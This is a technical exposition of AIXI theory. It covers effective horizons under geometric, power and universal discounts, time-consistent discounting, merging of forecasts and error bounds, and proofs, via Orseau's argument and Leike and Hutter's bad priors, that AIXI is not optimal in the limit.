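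The discounts also differ in how much the horizon grows as ε shrinks. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 229 steps to the geometric horizon but multiplies the power horizon by about ten. The choice of ε also matters when reading older results, because Hutter's 2006 paper defines the effective horizon as the point beyond which half the weight remains. For γ = 0.95, that point is 14 steps away, and Hutter remarks that such an agent will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps. Covering all but 1% of the weight takes 90 steps.

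A designer might accept a growing horizon because any fixed one is too short for some task. Hutter notes that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Power discounting avoids choosing a time scale in advance. He compares it with people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter likewise want to allow agents that become less short-sighted with age. They also found that the horizon's growth rate determines whether any agent can be optimal in the limit.

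### A horizon that no program can bound

Hutter favoured the discount γ_t = 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number t, and called it the universal discount. Its sum is at most 1, and it falls off more slowly than any computable discount with a finite sum, up to a constant factor. The time scale therefore depends on the environment. If a task requires a more impatient agent, making later rewards smaller has the same effect.

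According to Hutter, the effective horizon of this discount grows faster than any computable function. To see why no computable function f can be an upper bound on it, suppose that for some ε below 1, H_t(ε) ≤ f(t) at every t. Let t_0 = 1 and t_(j+1) = t_j + f(t_j). Each jump from t_j to t_(j+1) multiplies the remaining weight by at most ε, so at most ε^j of it is left after j jumps. But a program can compute t_j from j alone, so K(t_j) exceeds K(j) by at most a constant. Since K(j) is at most about log₂ j + 2 log₂ log₂ j, the weight on step t_j is at least a positive constant divided by j(log₂ j)². For large j this exceeds ε^j, a contradiction.

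An agent with this discount could therefore never compute a look-ahead that it knew to be sufficient at every age. The discount weights would also rise and fall irregularly, because they depend on how simply each time step can be described. Step 2^20 has a short description, so a reward there would count for more than a reward at a typical step shortly before it. Leike's thesis assumes a computable discount function and so excludes this one. *On the Computability of AIXI* assumes only that a program can approximate the weights from below. This is possible here because a search can keep finding shorter programs for t.

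### Horizons that slide forward

The argument about replanning relies on each weight belonging to a fixed date. Many planners instead attach weights to delays, so a reward ten steps away has the same weight whatever the agent's age. The relative weight of two future dates can then change as they approach, and the agent may abandon its earlier plan.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + κd when it is d days away, reproduces this pattern. With κ = 0.2, $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7.

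Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discounting rule is time-consistent, meaning such reversals are impossible, if and only if the weights used at each later step are a constant multiple of the original weights on the remaining steps. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. But if the ratio of two weights changes, the agent reverses its ranking of some pair of rewards.

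If the discount weights d_0, d_1, d_2, … depend only on delay, each step forward in time changes a date's weight from d_(j+1) to d_j. The agent's preferences stay consistent over time only if the ratio d_(j+1)/d_j is the same for all j, which makes the discount geometric. Power discounting is also consistent if the weight t^−β is attached to the date t rather than to the delay, because the relative weight of any two dates then never changes, even though the agent's horizon grows.

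An agent that plans over a sliding window can fail completely. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or collect a reward, which it can do only once. Collecting at step t gives t/(t + 1), so the available rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next one plans at step 1 to wait and then collect 2/3. At step 2 it sees that 3/4 will be available at step 3, so it waits again. It delays in the same way at every step and never collects a reward.

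A geometric discounter does collect its reward, because waiting from step t to step t + 1 raises its weighted reward only if (t + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, it stops at step 9 and receives a reward of 0.9. Waiting until step 10 would give the same weighted reward.

The inequality from the replanning argument explains the difference. The window agent also satisfies W_t ≤ E(r_t + W_(t+1)), with all weights equal to 1. But its expected future reward W_n never shrinks to zero, so the inequality can hold even if the agent expects a reward at every step and never collects one. Under discounting, the total weight is finite, and each delay reduces the weight that remains.

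Cutting off a consistent discount at a sufficient depth is therefore much safer than using an equal-weight window. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that the loss from changing plans, judged by the agent's original weights, is at most the sum of certain differences between the weightings it uses at different times. Rounding errors in a geometric discount, for example, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases where the loss nearly reaches this bound.

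*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates such procrastination in a simulation. The agent knew its environment exactly. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work on a task that gave 1,000 after six consecutive steps. With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once and then begin the task. It never began, and earned 792 over 200 steps, when repeating the task would have earned 33,000. The simulated agents with geometric discounting showed no such inconsistency, but those with γ of 0.4 or less consistently preferred the small reward because their horizon was too short.

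An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable policy of this kind always exists when the weights have a finite sum. In the cashing-in example, the two-step agent has exactly two stable policies, one that cashes in at every odd step and one that cashes in at every even step. One of them earns 1/2 and the other 2/3, but the definition of stability does not determine which one the agent follows. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

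Even a rapidly growing window does not solve the problem. In a footnote to his 2002 paper on self-optimising policies, Hutter warns that planning at step k up to step k² can lead to very poor performance. In the cashing-in example, an agent with such a window and equal weights would wait at every step from step 2 onwards, because the window always contains a later, larger payment. Chess programs commonly search to a fixed depth without serious trouble, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that this is because most strategic games do not reward endless postponement.

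### When no finite horizon is enough

Without discounting, the cashing-in problem has no best policy even for an agent that never changes its mind. Cashing in at step t earns t/(t + 1), so cashing in one step later always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses essentially this example, with a payment of 1 − 1/t, to show that a well-defined goal can lack an optimal policy.

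Here, an agent with a lifetime of m steps cashes in at step m and earns almost 1 when m is large. As m grows, the agent cashes in later and later, so the best m-step policies converge to the policy of never cashing in. That policy has value 0, even though the values of the m-step policies converge to 1. Hutter summed up this behaviour as "immortal agents are lazy". The same thing happens in his example of work and holidays.

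An agent in the cashing-in problem can still come as close to 1 as it likes by committing to act at a fixed step. Acting at step 99, for example, earns 0.99. But an agent that extends its horizon without limit no longer has a reason to stop at any particular step.

Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases with a continuity condition. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. The function is continuous if events late enough in a history can change its utility only slightly. More precisely, for every infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps must come arbitrarily close to its own as n grows.

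A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition because, once the first n steps are fixed, the rest of the history can change the sum by at most Γ_(n+1), which goes to zero as n grows. Undiscounted cashing in violates the condition at the history in which the agent always waits. That history has utility 0, but after any number of waiting steps, some continuation has utility close to 1.

If there are finitely many actions and percepts, the space of infinite histories is compact, so a continuous utility function is uniformly continuous. For each ε, there is then a single n such that, in every history, nothing after step n can change the utility by more than ε. The converse is immediate, so a finite look-ahead from the start determines utility to within any chosen ε exactly when the utility function is continuous.

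The truncation lemma also guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Policies form a compact space if two policies count as close when they agree for many steps, and by the lemma, close policies have nearly equal values. Any sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value therefore has a subsequence that converges to a policy that attains it.

Lattimore and Hutter tried to extend this result to weights with an infinite sum. They require that, under each policy, the expected reward still to come goes to zero over time. That condition is too weak, because undiscounted cashing in satisfies it but has no best policy. A policy that cashes in has nothing left to collect, and one that always waits never collects anything. Their proof needs the remaining reward to go to zero at a common rate for all policies. Discount weights with a finite sum ensure this, so the gap does not affect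 the usual discounted case.

An optimal policy can exist even when the utility function is discontinuous. If utility is 1 when the agent pulls the left lever infinitely often and 0 otherwise, always pulling left is optimal. But every finite history can still lead to either utility, so a planner with a finite horizon has no basis for preferring the left lever at any step.

Long-run average reward has the same defect. Discounted value can sometimes converge to the same limit as the average if the agent's horizon grows fast enough. Hutter (2006) considers a sequence of one reward of 1, two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on, whose average converges to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, the value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. Under the discount 1/(t(t + 1)), the horizon is proportional to the agent's age, so it covers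 more and more runs and the value converges to 1/2. Hutter proves that the value converges to the limit of the average for any reward sequence whose average converges, provided that the discount weights never increase and that Γ_t/γ_t, a close relative of the effective horizon, grows at least in proportion to t.

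## How fast do an agent's forecasts become accurate over a fixed, a growing or an infinite horizon?

AIXI plans with its mixture ξ rather than with the true environment μ, so looking far enough ahead helps only if ξ's forecasts over that distance are accurate. For the actions the agent takes, these forecasts converge to those of μ. If the horizon has a fixed length, the expected number of steps with a bad forecast also has a bound that depends only on the horizon and the prior weight of μ. If the horizon grows with the agent's age or is infinite, the forecasts still converge, but no bound of this kind exists.

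### Weak and strong merging

Suppose a forecaster only observes its data and does not act. A true distribution P generates the data x_1, x_2, …, and the forecaster predicts them with its own distribution Q, updating by Bayes' rule. The total variation distance over m steps, D_t(m), is the largest difference at step t between the probabilities that P and Q give, based on the data so far, to any event determined by the next m symbols. If D_t(m) is 0.1, the probability Q gives to any such event differs from the true probability by at most ten percentage points.

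Q merges weakly with P if D_t(m) goes to zero for every fixed m, with probability 1 under P. It merges strongly if D_t(∞) goes to zero. D_t(∞) also covers events that no finite stretch of data can settle, such as "a 1 never appears again".

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Q merges strongly with P if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem with two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same data forever. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both expect their opinions to converge.

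A mixture ξ meets the condition automatically because it is a sum that includes w·μ, where w is the prior weight of μ, so every event has at least w times as much probability under ξ as under μ. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a short proof of convergence for a deterministic μ. Let α be the sequence that μ generates. The probability ξ(α_1…α_n) never increases as n grows and never falls below w, so it converges to some c > 0. Given everything before step t, ξ assigns the stretch from step t to step n the probability ξ(α_1…α_n)/ξ(α_1…α_{t−1}), which tends to c/c = 1 as t grows, however far away n is.

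When μ is random, its posterior weight plays a similar role. With probability 1, this weight converges to a positive number, which need not be 1. Bayes' rule updates the weight at each step by multiplying it by the ratio of μ's probability to ξ's for what was observed. Once the weight is close to its limit, the product of later ratios stays close to 1, so μ and ξ give almost the same probability to whatever happens next, over any number of steps.

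Leike sets out the conditions for weak merging that Kalai and Lehrer gave in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1994). Q merges weakly with P if the ratio of their probabilities for each new symbol converges to 1 with probability 1, and weak merging implies that the ratio converges to 1 in probability. Accuracy one step ahead is therefore enough for accuracy any fixed number of steps ahead, because the product of a fixed number of ratios close to 1 is also close to 1, though the product of infinitely many may not be. Kalai and Lehrer also proved a converse to the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, showing that strong merging requires absolute continuity if P and Q give probability zero to the same finite strings. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) likewise describes absolute continuity as essentially necessary.

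Kalai and Lehrer's interest in merging came from game theory. They used it to study rational players in an infinitely repeated game, according to *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025). The players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, as long as equilibrium play is absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs.

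Laplace's rule merges weakly, but not strongly, with a biased coin. After n tosses, the rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s + 1)/(n + 2). If the true probability is 0.6, the estimate converges to 0.6, so the rule merges weakly with the coin. But the rule amounts to a uniform prior over all possible biases, which gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.6. That probability remains zero after any amount of data, while the true distribution gives the same event probability 1. D_t(∞) therefore equals 1 at every step.

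No single forecaster can merge strongly with every possible coin. The events "the long-run frequency is r" are mutually exclusive for different r, so a forecaster can give positive probability to only countably many of them. The mixture ξ avoids this problem because its class contains only countably many environments, and so only countably many biases.

### Forecasting the value of one's own policy

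These results apply to an agent once its policy π is fixed. π and μ together generate a distribution over histories, as do π and ξ. Every event still has at least w times as much probability under ξ as under μ, so the forecasts merge strongly along the histories that π produces in μ. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so V_ξ^π and V_μ^π differ by at most D_t(∞). Leike concludes that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1, for every policy and every environment in the class.

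With a bounded effective horizon, weak merging is enough for the agent's value estimates to converge. Rewards beyond H_t(ε) steps can change the true or estimated value by at most ε, so the estimate's error is at most D_t(m) + ε when m = H_t(ε). If one-step forecasts converge only on average over time, the value estimates also converge on average. Leike shows this for the speed prior, which is related to Solomonoff's prior but gives less weight to slow programs, in environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

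When the horizon grows, weak merging may not be enough for accurate value estimates. Suppose every reward is 1, but a forecaster believes that at each step k the rewards, if they have not already stopped, will stop forever with probability 1/(k + 1). Over any fixed number of steps this risk tends to zero, so the forecaster merges weakly with the truth. But at every age t, it gives the rewards only about a 1/2 chance of lasting until step 2t. Its estimate of value therefore stays near 1/2 under the power discount t^−2, although it converges to the true value of 1 under geometric discounting. A mixture that gives the true environment any positive weight cannot make this mistake, because it gives at least that much probability to the rewards never stopping, while this forecaster gives that event probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · …, which is zero.

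These results apply only to forecasts under the agent's own policy, and the agent learns nothing from them about actions it never takes. In the lever example, an agent that always pulls left estimates the value of its own policy exactly, but that value may be 0.4 below the best achievable value.

This convergence restricts which errors can last. AIXI's policy has the highest value under ξ, and in the limit its true value matches that estimate. If a better policy π* exists in μ, ξ must therefore underestimate its value. Suppose AIXI's true value is 0.6 and that of π* is 1. Once the estimate of AIXI's value has converged, ξ's estimate for π* can be no higher than about 0.6, or AIXI would have followed π*. An agent discovers that it has overrated a plan by trying it, but exploration fails when it underrates a plan and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

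### Counting bad forecasts over a fixed horizon

The rate of convergence follows from a bound on the total error. Measure the error at step t by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to the next percept:

d_t = E[ln(μ(e_t | past) / ξ(e_t | past))],

where μ generates e_t and "past" includes the latest action. The divergence is zero only if the two forecasts agree. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the errors over n steps add up to the logarithm of a single ratio:

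E[d_1 + … + d_n] = E[ln(μ(e_1…e_n | a_1…a_n) / ξ(e_1…e_n | a_1…a_n))] ≤ ln(1/w).

The inequality holds because ξ is always at least w·μ. Its bound does not depend on n, so the expected total is finite even over an infinite lifetime.

For a forecast of the next m steps, the KL divergence over steps t to t + m − 1 is the expected sum of the one-step errors d_t, …, d_(t+m−1), by the chain rule. Summing these m-step divergences over all t counts each one-step error at most m times, so their expected total is at most m · ln(1/w).

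Pinsker's inequality converts this into total variation distance, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A distance above δ therefore requires a divergence above 2δ². It follows that

expected number of steps with D_t(m) > δ ≤ m · ln(1/w) / (2δ²).

For example, geometric discounting with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 459 steps at ε = 0.01. Suppose the true environment has prior weight 2^−100, and a forecast counts as bad if it is off by more than δ = 0.1. The bound on the number of steps with bad forecasts is then 459 · 69.3/0.02, or about 1.6 million. On all other steps, the agent's estimate of its own value is within 0.11 of the true value. For single-step forecasts, the bound is about 3,500.

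The bound grows slowly with complexity. One more bit in the description of μ halves w and adds about 16,000 steps. Requiring more accuracy raises the bound faster, since halving δ multiplies it by four.

Because the bound limits an expectation, a particular run can do worse. By Markov's inequality, the probability of more than 32 million bad steps is at most 5%. For one-step forecasts, Hutter cites a much sharper result, which shows that the probability of exceeding the total is exponentially small. With the same w and δ, the chance of more than 9,000 bad one-step forecasts is below 1 in 20,000. The m-step bound also improves if the history is deterministic. Each bad forecast then accounts for at least −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, of the total, so there are never more than about 302,000 of them.

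A two-environment example shows that no better proof could remove the factor m. Let the constant environment always send 0, and let the switching environment send 0 before step k and 1 from step k onwards. Each has prior weight 1/2, and the constant environment is the true one. Both send the same data before step k, so the forecast for step k is wrong by 1/2. Every window that includes step k therefore contains this error, and exactly m windows of length m do so (if k is at least m). For δ just below 1/2, the bound gives about 1.4m.

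### When the horizon grows

Under the power discount t^−2, the effective horizon at ε = 0.01 is about 99t. An agent at step t then needs forecasts that reach step 100t, so the error at step k affects its forecasts at every step from about k/100 to k. Adding up the divergences now counts d_k about 0.99k times, and the bound on their total becomes

0.99 · E[d_1 + 2d_2 + 3d_3 + …].

This sum can be infinite even though d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + … has a finite expectation. For instance, errors of 1/k² have a finite total, but multiplying each by k gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges.

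In the switching-environment example, an agent with this horizon makes bad forecasts on about 0.99k steps, even though the true environment has a prior weight of 1/2. With an infinite horizon, all the forecasts up to step k are bad. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no formula in w and δ alone can bound the number of bad steps for either horizon.

The forecasts still converge. Strong merging covers the whole infinite future and therefore every growing window, and in each environment the number of bad steps is finite with probability 1. But the Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives no convergence rate to replace the lost one.

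### Few errors, at unknown dates

Even for a fixed horizon, the bound limits how many bad steps occur, but not when they occur. In the two-environment example with m = 1, the agent makes a single bad forecast, at step k. Hutter (2005) makes the same point in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* about any quantity whose squares have a finite sum. One can bound how often the quantity exceeds ε, but "no statement is possible for which t these deviations occur".

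Solomonoff's universal predictor, called M, shows how late they can be in the simplest possible environment. Suppose the data are an endless string of zeros. After n zeros, M gives the next symbol a probability of being 1 of

M(1 | 0…0) ≈ 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor,

where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n. Hutter's 2007 paper derives the equivalent formula for a string of ones.

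The lower bound in the formula comes from a program that contains the shortest description of n, prints n zeros and then prints a 1. Its length is K(n) plus a constant, so it contributes at least a constant times 2^−K(n) to M's probability of that string. The upper bound holds because the strings "n zeros, then a 1" exclude one another for different n, so their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, and the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory says that no such list of numbers can exceed 2^−K(n) by more than a constant factor. Dividing by M's probability of n zeros changes the bounds by at most a constant factor, because the short program "print 0 forever" keeps that probability above a positive constant.

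For most n, 2^−K(n) is below 1/n, so M soon predicts 0 as the next symbol with high probability. But the probability of a 1 rises again whenever n has a short description. For example, n = 2^(2^20) has about 316,000 digits. A typical number of that size needs a description of about a million bits, but this one needs little more than a description of 20. M therefore assigns a 1 a far higher probability at this step than at almost any earlier step.

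The peaks eventually shrink, because only finitely many numbers have descriptions below any given length. Fewer than 2^b numbers have K(n) < b, so apart from the constant factor, the probability M gives to a 1 exceeds 2^−b on fewer than 2^b steps. The last of those steps is the largest number with a description shorter than b bits, and it grows faster than any computable function of b. No program can therefore calculate, for every b, a step by which all these errors will have occurred.

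Solomonoff's finite total does not imply that the expected squared error at the nth prediction converges to zero "faster than 1/n", although *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* draws that conclusion from it. On the string of zeros, for every large j, the squared error at n = 2^j is at least a constant divided by j²(log₂ j)^4, which is far more than 1/n = 2^−j.

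Hutter concedes that the peaks look odd but does not find them absurd, since people expected software failures on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. He adds that we often don't know when a sequence began. For example, nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen, and averaging over the possible numbers smooths out the peaks, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also observes. This helps a forecaster that starts watching partway through, but not an agent whose history begins at step 1, because that agent knows its age exactly.

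Some narrower classes have bounds on the error at a given step. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution with parameter θ, Hutter bounds the expected squared error at step n by a constant times K(θ)/n. The general class has no such bound because, for any chosen step, it contains environments that behave identically up to that step and then diverge.

The same string of zeros shows how much the horizon matters:

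- For the next symbol, the probability that M wrongly gives to a 1 is below a constant times 1/n at most steps, with occasional peaks.
- For a window from step n to step 100n, the error is never that small, because the window always contains a power of two. If 2^j is the next power of two after n, the error is at least a constant divided by j(log₂ j)². Raising n from a million to a trillion lowers this floor only by a factor of about three.
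- For the infinite future, the error is roughly the sum of 2^−K(k) over all k from n onwards. This is the remaining weight under Hutter's universal discount from the previous section, and no computable function that goes to zero is an upper bound on it.

The last claim holds for the same reason that no program can bound that discount's effective horizon. If a computable function goes to zero, a program can find steps where it is tiny. Those steps have short descriptions, so the error there is far larger than the function's value.

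The same reasoning shows that the weighted sum for growing horizons is infinite here, even if the horizon grows much more slowly than the agent's age, as long as it is computable, never shrinks and has no upper limit.

### Errors still to come

The earlier argument also bounds the errors that remain after any history, with the posterior weight of μ in place of its prior weight. If the posterior weight is 1/4, the expected KL error still to come is at most ln 4, or about 1.4. For δ = 0.1, the expected number of bad 459-step forecasts still to come is then at most 32,000.

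Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, express the remaining error through description lengths. After data x of length l, they show that the expected future error of M is at most

(K(μ | x) + K(l)) · ln 2, plus a constant,

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ when it has x as input. The more x reveals about μ, the smaller the bound.

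Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated picture forever. A random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound on the total error is in the millions. After one copy of the picture, a short program can describe the rest of the sequence, and the bound on the remaining error is a constant. They contrast this with a learner that never sees the picture and finds out only whether each guess was right. Its errors can grow as 2^K(μ) instead of K(μ).

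They prove that the term K(l) cannot be removed in general. One of their proofs again uses a string of zeros, this time with a true sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. After the zeros, the position of the switch can be computed from the length of x, so K(μ | x) is at most a constant. But M gives the coming 1 a probability of only about 2^−K(l), so its KL error at that step is about K(l) · ln 2.

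A second bound replaces K(l) with the logarithm of M(x)/μ(x), which measures how untypical the data x are for μ. It also replaces K(μ | x) with a stricter complexity, for which the program may not extract information from the length of x. On a sequence that is random with respect to μ, this bound does not increase with l. A forecaster cannot use either bound to calculate how many errors it will still make, because both depend on the unknown μ and on incomputable complexities.

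## Is AIXI itself optimal in the limit?

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but that policy can remain far from optimal forever. In the class of all computable environments, AIXI meets none of the three criteria for optimality in the limit (strong, in mean or weak), whatever positive weights its prior gives to the environments. Hutter had conjectured that it would meet the weak criterion. He had also proved a theorem that readers can easily mistake for a proof of AIXI's optimality.

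### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

Hutter proved in 2002 that if a self-optimising policy exists for a class of environments, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because one published version leaves unclear which histories it covers. In his restatement, some policy π produces a history in the true environment μ. Suppose there are policies π_1, π_2, … such that, for every environment ν in the class, the gap between π_t's value and the best value in ν goes to zero along that history. Then the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ also goes to zero along the same history.

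The proof takes one line. With w(ν | h) for the posterior weight of ν after history h,

w(μ | h) · (Bayes gap in μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · (Bayes gap in ν) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · (π_t's gap in ν).

The first step holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under the mixture, and so the smallest weighted sum of gaps. The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the gap in that environment must.

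Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. In these processes, π_t can ignore the history, act at random for a while, estimate how the environment works and then follow the best policy for that estimate. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the random phase can grow too and still take up a vanishing share of the horizon. For a fixed lifetime of m steps, Hutter lets the random phase last about m^(2/3) steps. The random phase and the remaining estimation error then each lower average reward by about m^(−1/3), up to a constant that depends on the environment. Ignoring that constant, each loss is roughly 1% for a lifetime of a million steps.

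This result covers an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. AIXI's mixture includes all computable environments, so the result does not apply to AIXI even when the true environment is ergodic.

AIXI's class of environments does not meet the theorem's condition. The earlier lever example showed this for geometric discounting, and a small change extends it to every discount function. The left lever still gives a reward of 0.6, but the first pull of the right lever now fixes every reward from then on at 1 in one environment and at 0 in the other. For an agent that has only pulled left so far, let q be the expected share of the remaining discount weight from its first right pull onwards. Its gap from the optimal value is then 0.4(1 − q) in the first environment and 0.6q in the second, and for any q, at least one of these is 0.24 or more.

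An agent that does not know μ cannot check how large the gap is. Leike therefore rejects the idea of repairing AIXI by letting another policy explore until the gap is small and then switching to AIXI.

### How a good enough option ends exploration

The theorem does not cover AIXI, so it does not settle whether AIXI is optimal in the limit. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, using an argument about when exploration stops.

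For example, suppose an agent chooses between two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step k and 1 from step k onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right lever giving 0 forever, and splits the other 1/2 among the possible values of k, with probability 1/(2k(k + 1)) for each.

With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 0.4 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 in discounted reward if it finds that the right lever works, and loses 0.6 if the pull fails. Pulling the lever therefore increases expected discounted reward if the chance of success is above 3/23, or about 0.13. At step 1 the chance is 1/4, so the agent has good reason to explore.

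Suppose a pull at step s fails. This rules out every starting step up to s, and all the later ones together have a remaining probability of 1/(s + 2). However long the agent waits, its belief that the lever has started working can't rise above 1/(s + 2). From s = 6 onwards, that is at most 1/8, which is too low to justify another pull. The first failed pull at step 6 or later is therefore the agent's last. If the lever starts working one step later, the agent earns 0.6 forever when it could earn 1.

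Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI stops exploring once it has "sufficient certainty" about its environment. In this example, sufficient certainty can leave a one-in-eight chance that a much better option is available. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* contains a similar example, also with a discount factor of 0.9. In it, a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early but gives up after a disappointing result at step 100.

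Raising the discount factor γ only delays the agent's last pull. With γ = 0.99, the last pull is the first one that fails at step 66 or later. A growing horizon solves the problem in this example. Under the power discount t^−2, a failed pull at step t lowers value by only about 0.6/t, so another test becomes worthwhile once the agent is about two and a half times as old as it was at the last one. The agent therefore keeps testing forever, at longer and longer intervals.

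### Orseau's argument for every prior

For the proof to cover agents with growing horizons as well, exploration must forfeit more reward as the horizon grows. In Leike's proof, the environment μ has a left lever that gives a reward of 1/2. Pulling the right lever at step t stops all reward for the next H_t(1/t) steps, after which both levers work as before. With γ = 0.99, a pull at step 1,000 leads to 688 steps without reward, and a pull at step 1,000,000 leads to 1,375.

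Suppose AIXI pulled the right lever infinitely often in μ. Each time, its true value would be at most 1/t, because only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight lies beyond the steps without reward. AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, as the previous section explained, so the estimate would have to go to zero at those times.

But it can't. Since μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Always pulling left earns 1/2 in μ, so it is worth at least w/2 under the mixture. AIXI picks the policy with the highest value under the mixture, so its estimate is also at least w/2 whenever it has a free choice of lever. This contradiction means AIXI pulls the right lever only finitely often.

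Let t_0 be a step after the last such pull and the period without reward that follows it. Take a second environment that is identical to μ up to t_0, but in which, from then on, pulling the right lever brings a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, because a program for it needs only the program for μ and the number t_0. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. It pulls left forever, and the gap is 1/2 at every step after t_0, so neither the gap, its average, nor its expectation goes to zero.

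The argument works equally well for any switching date after t_0, so AIXI fails in infinitely many environments. AIXI never rules these environments out, and each keeps at least its prior weight, but even together they don't make the expected gain from another test larger than the reward AIXI would give up to run it. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The argument doesn't determine how large t_0 is, so it can't be used to estimate how long a particular AIXI would keep exploring.

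Orseau's 2010 result already covered infinite horizons and any fixed prior. His *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) deals with agents whose horizon is computable. Computability matters in Leike's proof because the environment μ must compute H_t(1/t) to determine how long to withhold rewards. If no program could do that, μ would not belong to the class. The proof covers geometric and power discounting, but not Hutter's universal discount 2^−K(t), whose horizon grows faster than every computable function.

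### Three bad priors

For each prior, Orseau's argument produces some environments in which AIXI fails. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, instead asked how badly AIXI can behave in ordinary environments if someone deliberately chooses a bad prior. They kept every environment in the mixture and changed only the universal computer that determines the description lengths, and hence the weights.

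Their *indifference prior* makes an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps indifferent between all policies. The altered computer reads the first m bits of each program as instructions, one per step, for whether to swap the agent's two actions. It then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions. Since the mixture contains every possible list of instructions with equal weight, the agent reasons as if a fair coin toss decided at each step whether to swap its actions. Past experience does not help it predict the next toss, so neither action looks better than the other, and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

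This failure applies only to finite lifetimes. The computer must be built for a particular lifetime of m steps, and an agent that lives longer again has reason to prefer some actions over others. Leike and Hutter consider the construction unnatural because the altered computer has no programs of m bits or fewer.

The *dogmatic prior* can also keep AIXI from being optimal in the limit. The construction starts with any computable policy π, the dogma, and a small number ε. For each environment, it adds a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. In Leike's version, the copies together get weight 1 − ε and the original mixture gets ε. While the agent follows π, the copies and the originals make the same predictions, so these weights never change. Deviating is worth at most ε, because the originals have only weight ε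 and no reward exceeds 1. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

Suppose the dogma is "always pull left", ε = 0.1, and the left lever gives a reward of 0.6. AIXI will pull left forever as long as its forecast for the left lever stays above 0.1, even if the right lever always gives 1. A dogmatic prior can likewise trap AIXI on any lever with a positive expected reward, or in any rewarding loop of a Markov decision process.

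A shorter horizon can help AIXI here. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the dogma is a policy that gets exactly every third bit right. With a long horizon, AIXI expects an average reward of 1/3 from the dogma and sticks to it, although random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that with a horizon of one step, AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction. Once it has learned when the dogma errs, it expects a reward of about 0 for following the dogma at those steps, so the threat of getting 0 for deviating no longer deters it.

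Leike and Hutter also construct, for any computable policy, a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI's value at the start as close as desired to that policy's value in every environment. If the lifetime is finite, the prior can make the policy's action AIXI's only optimal action at every step, so the two values are equal.

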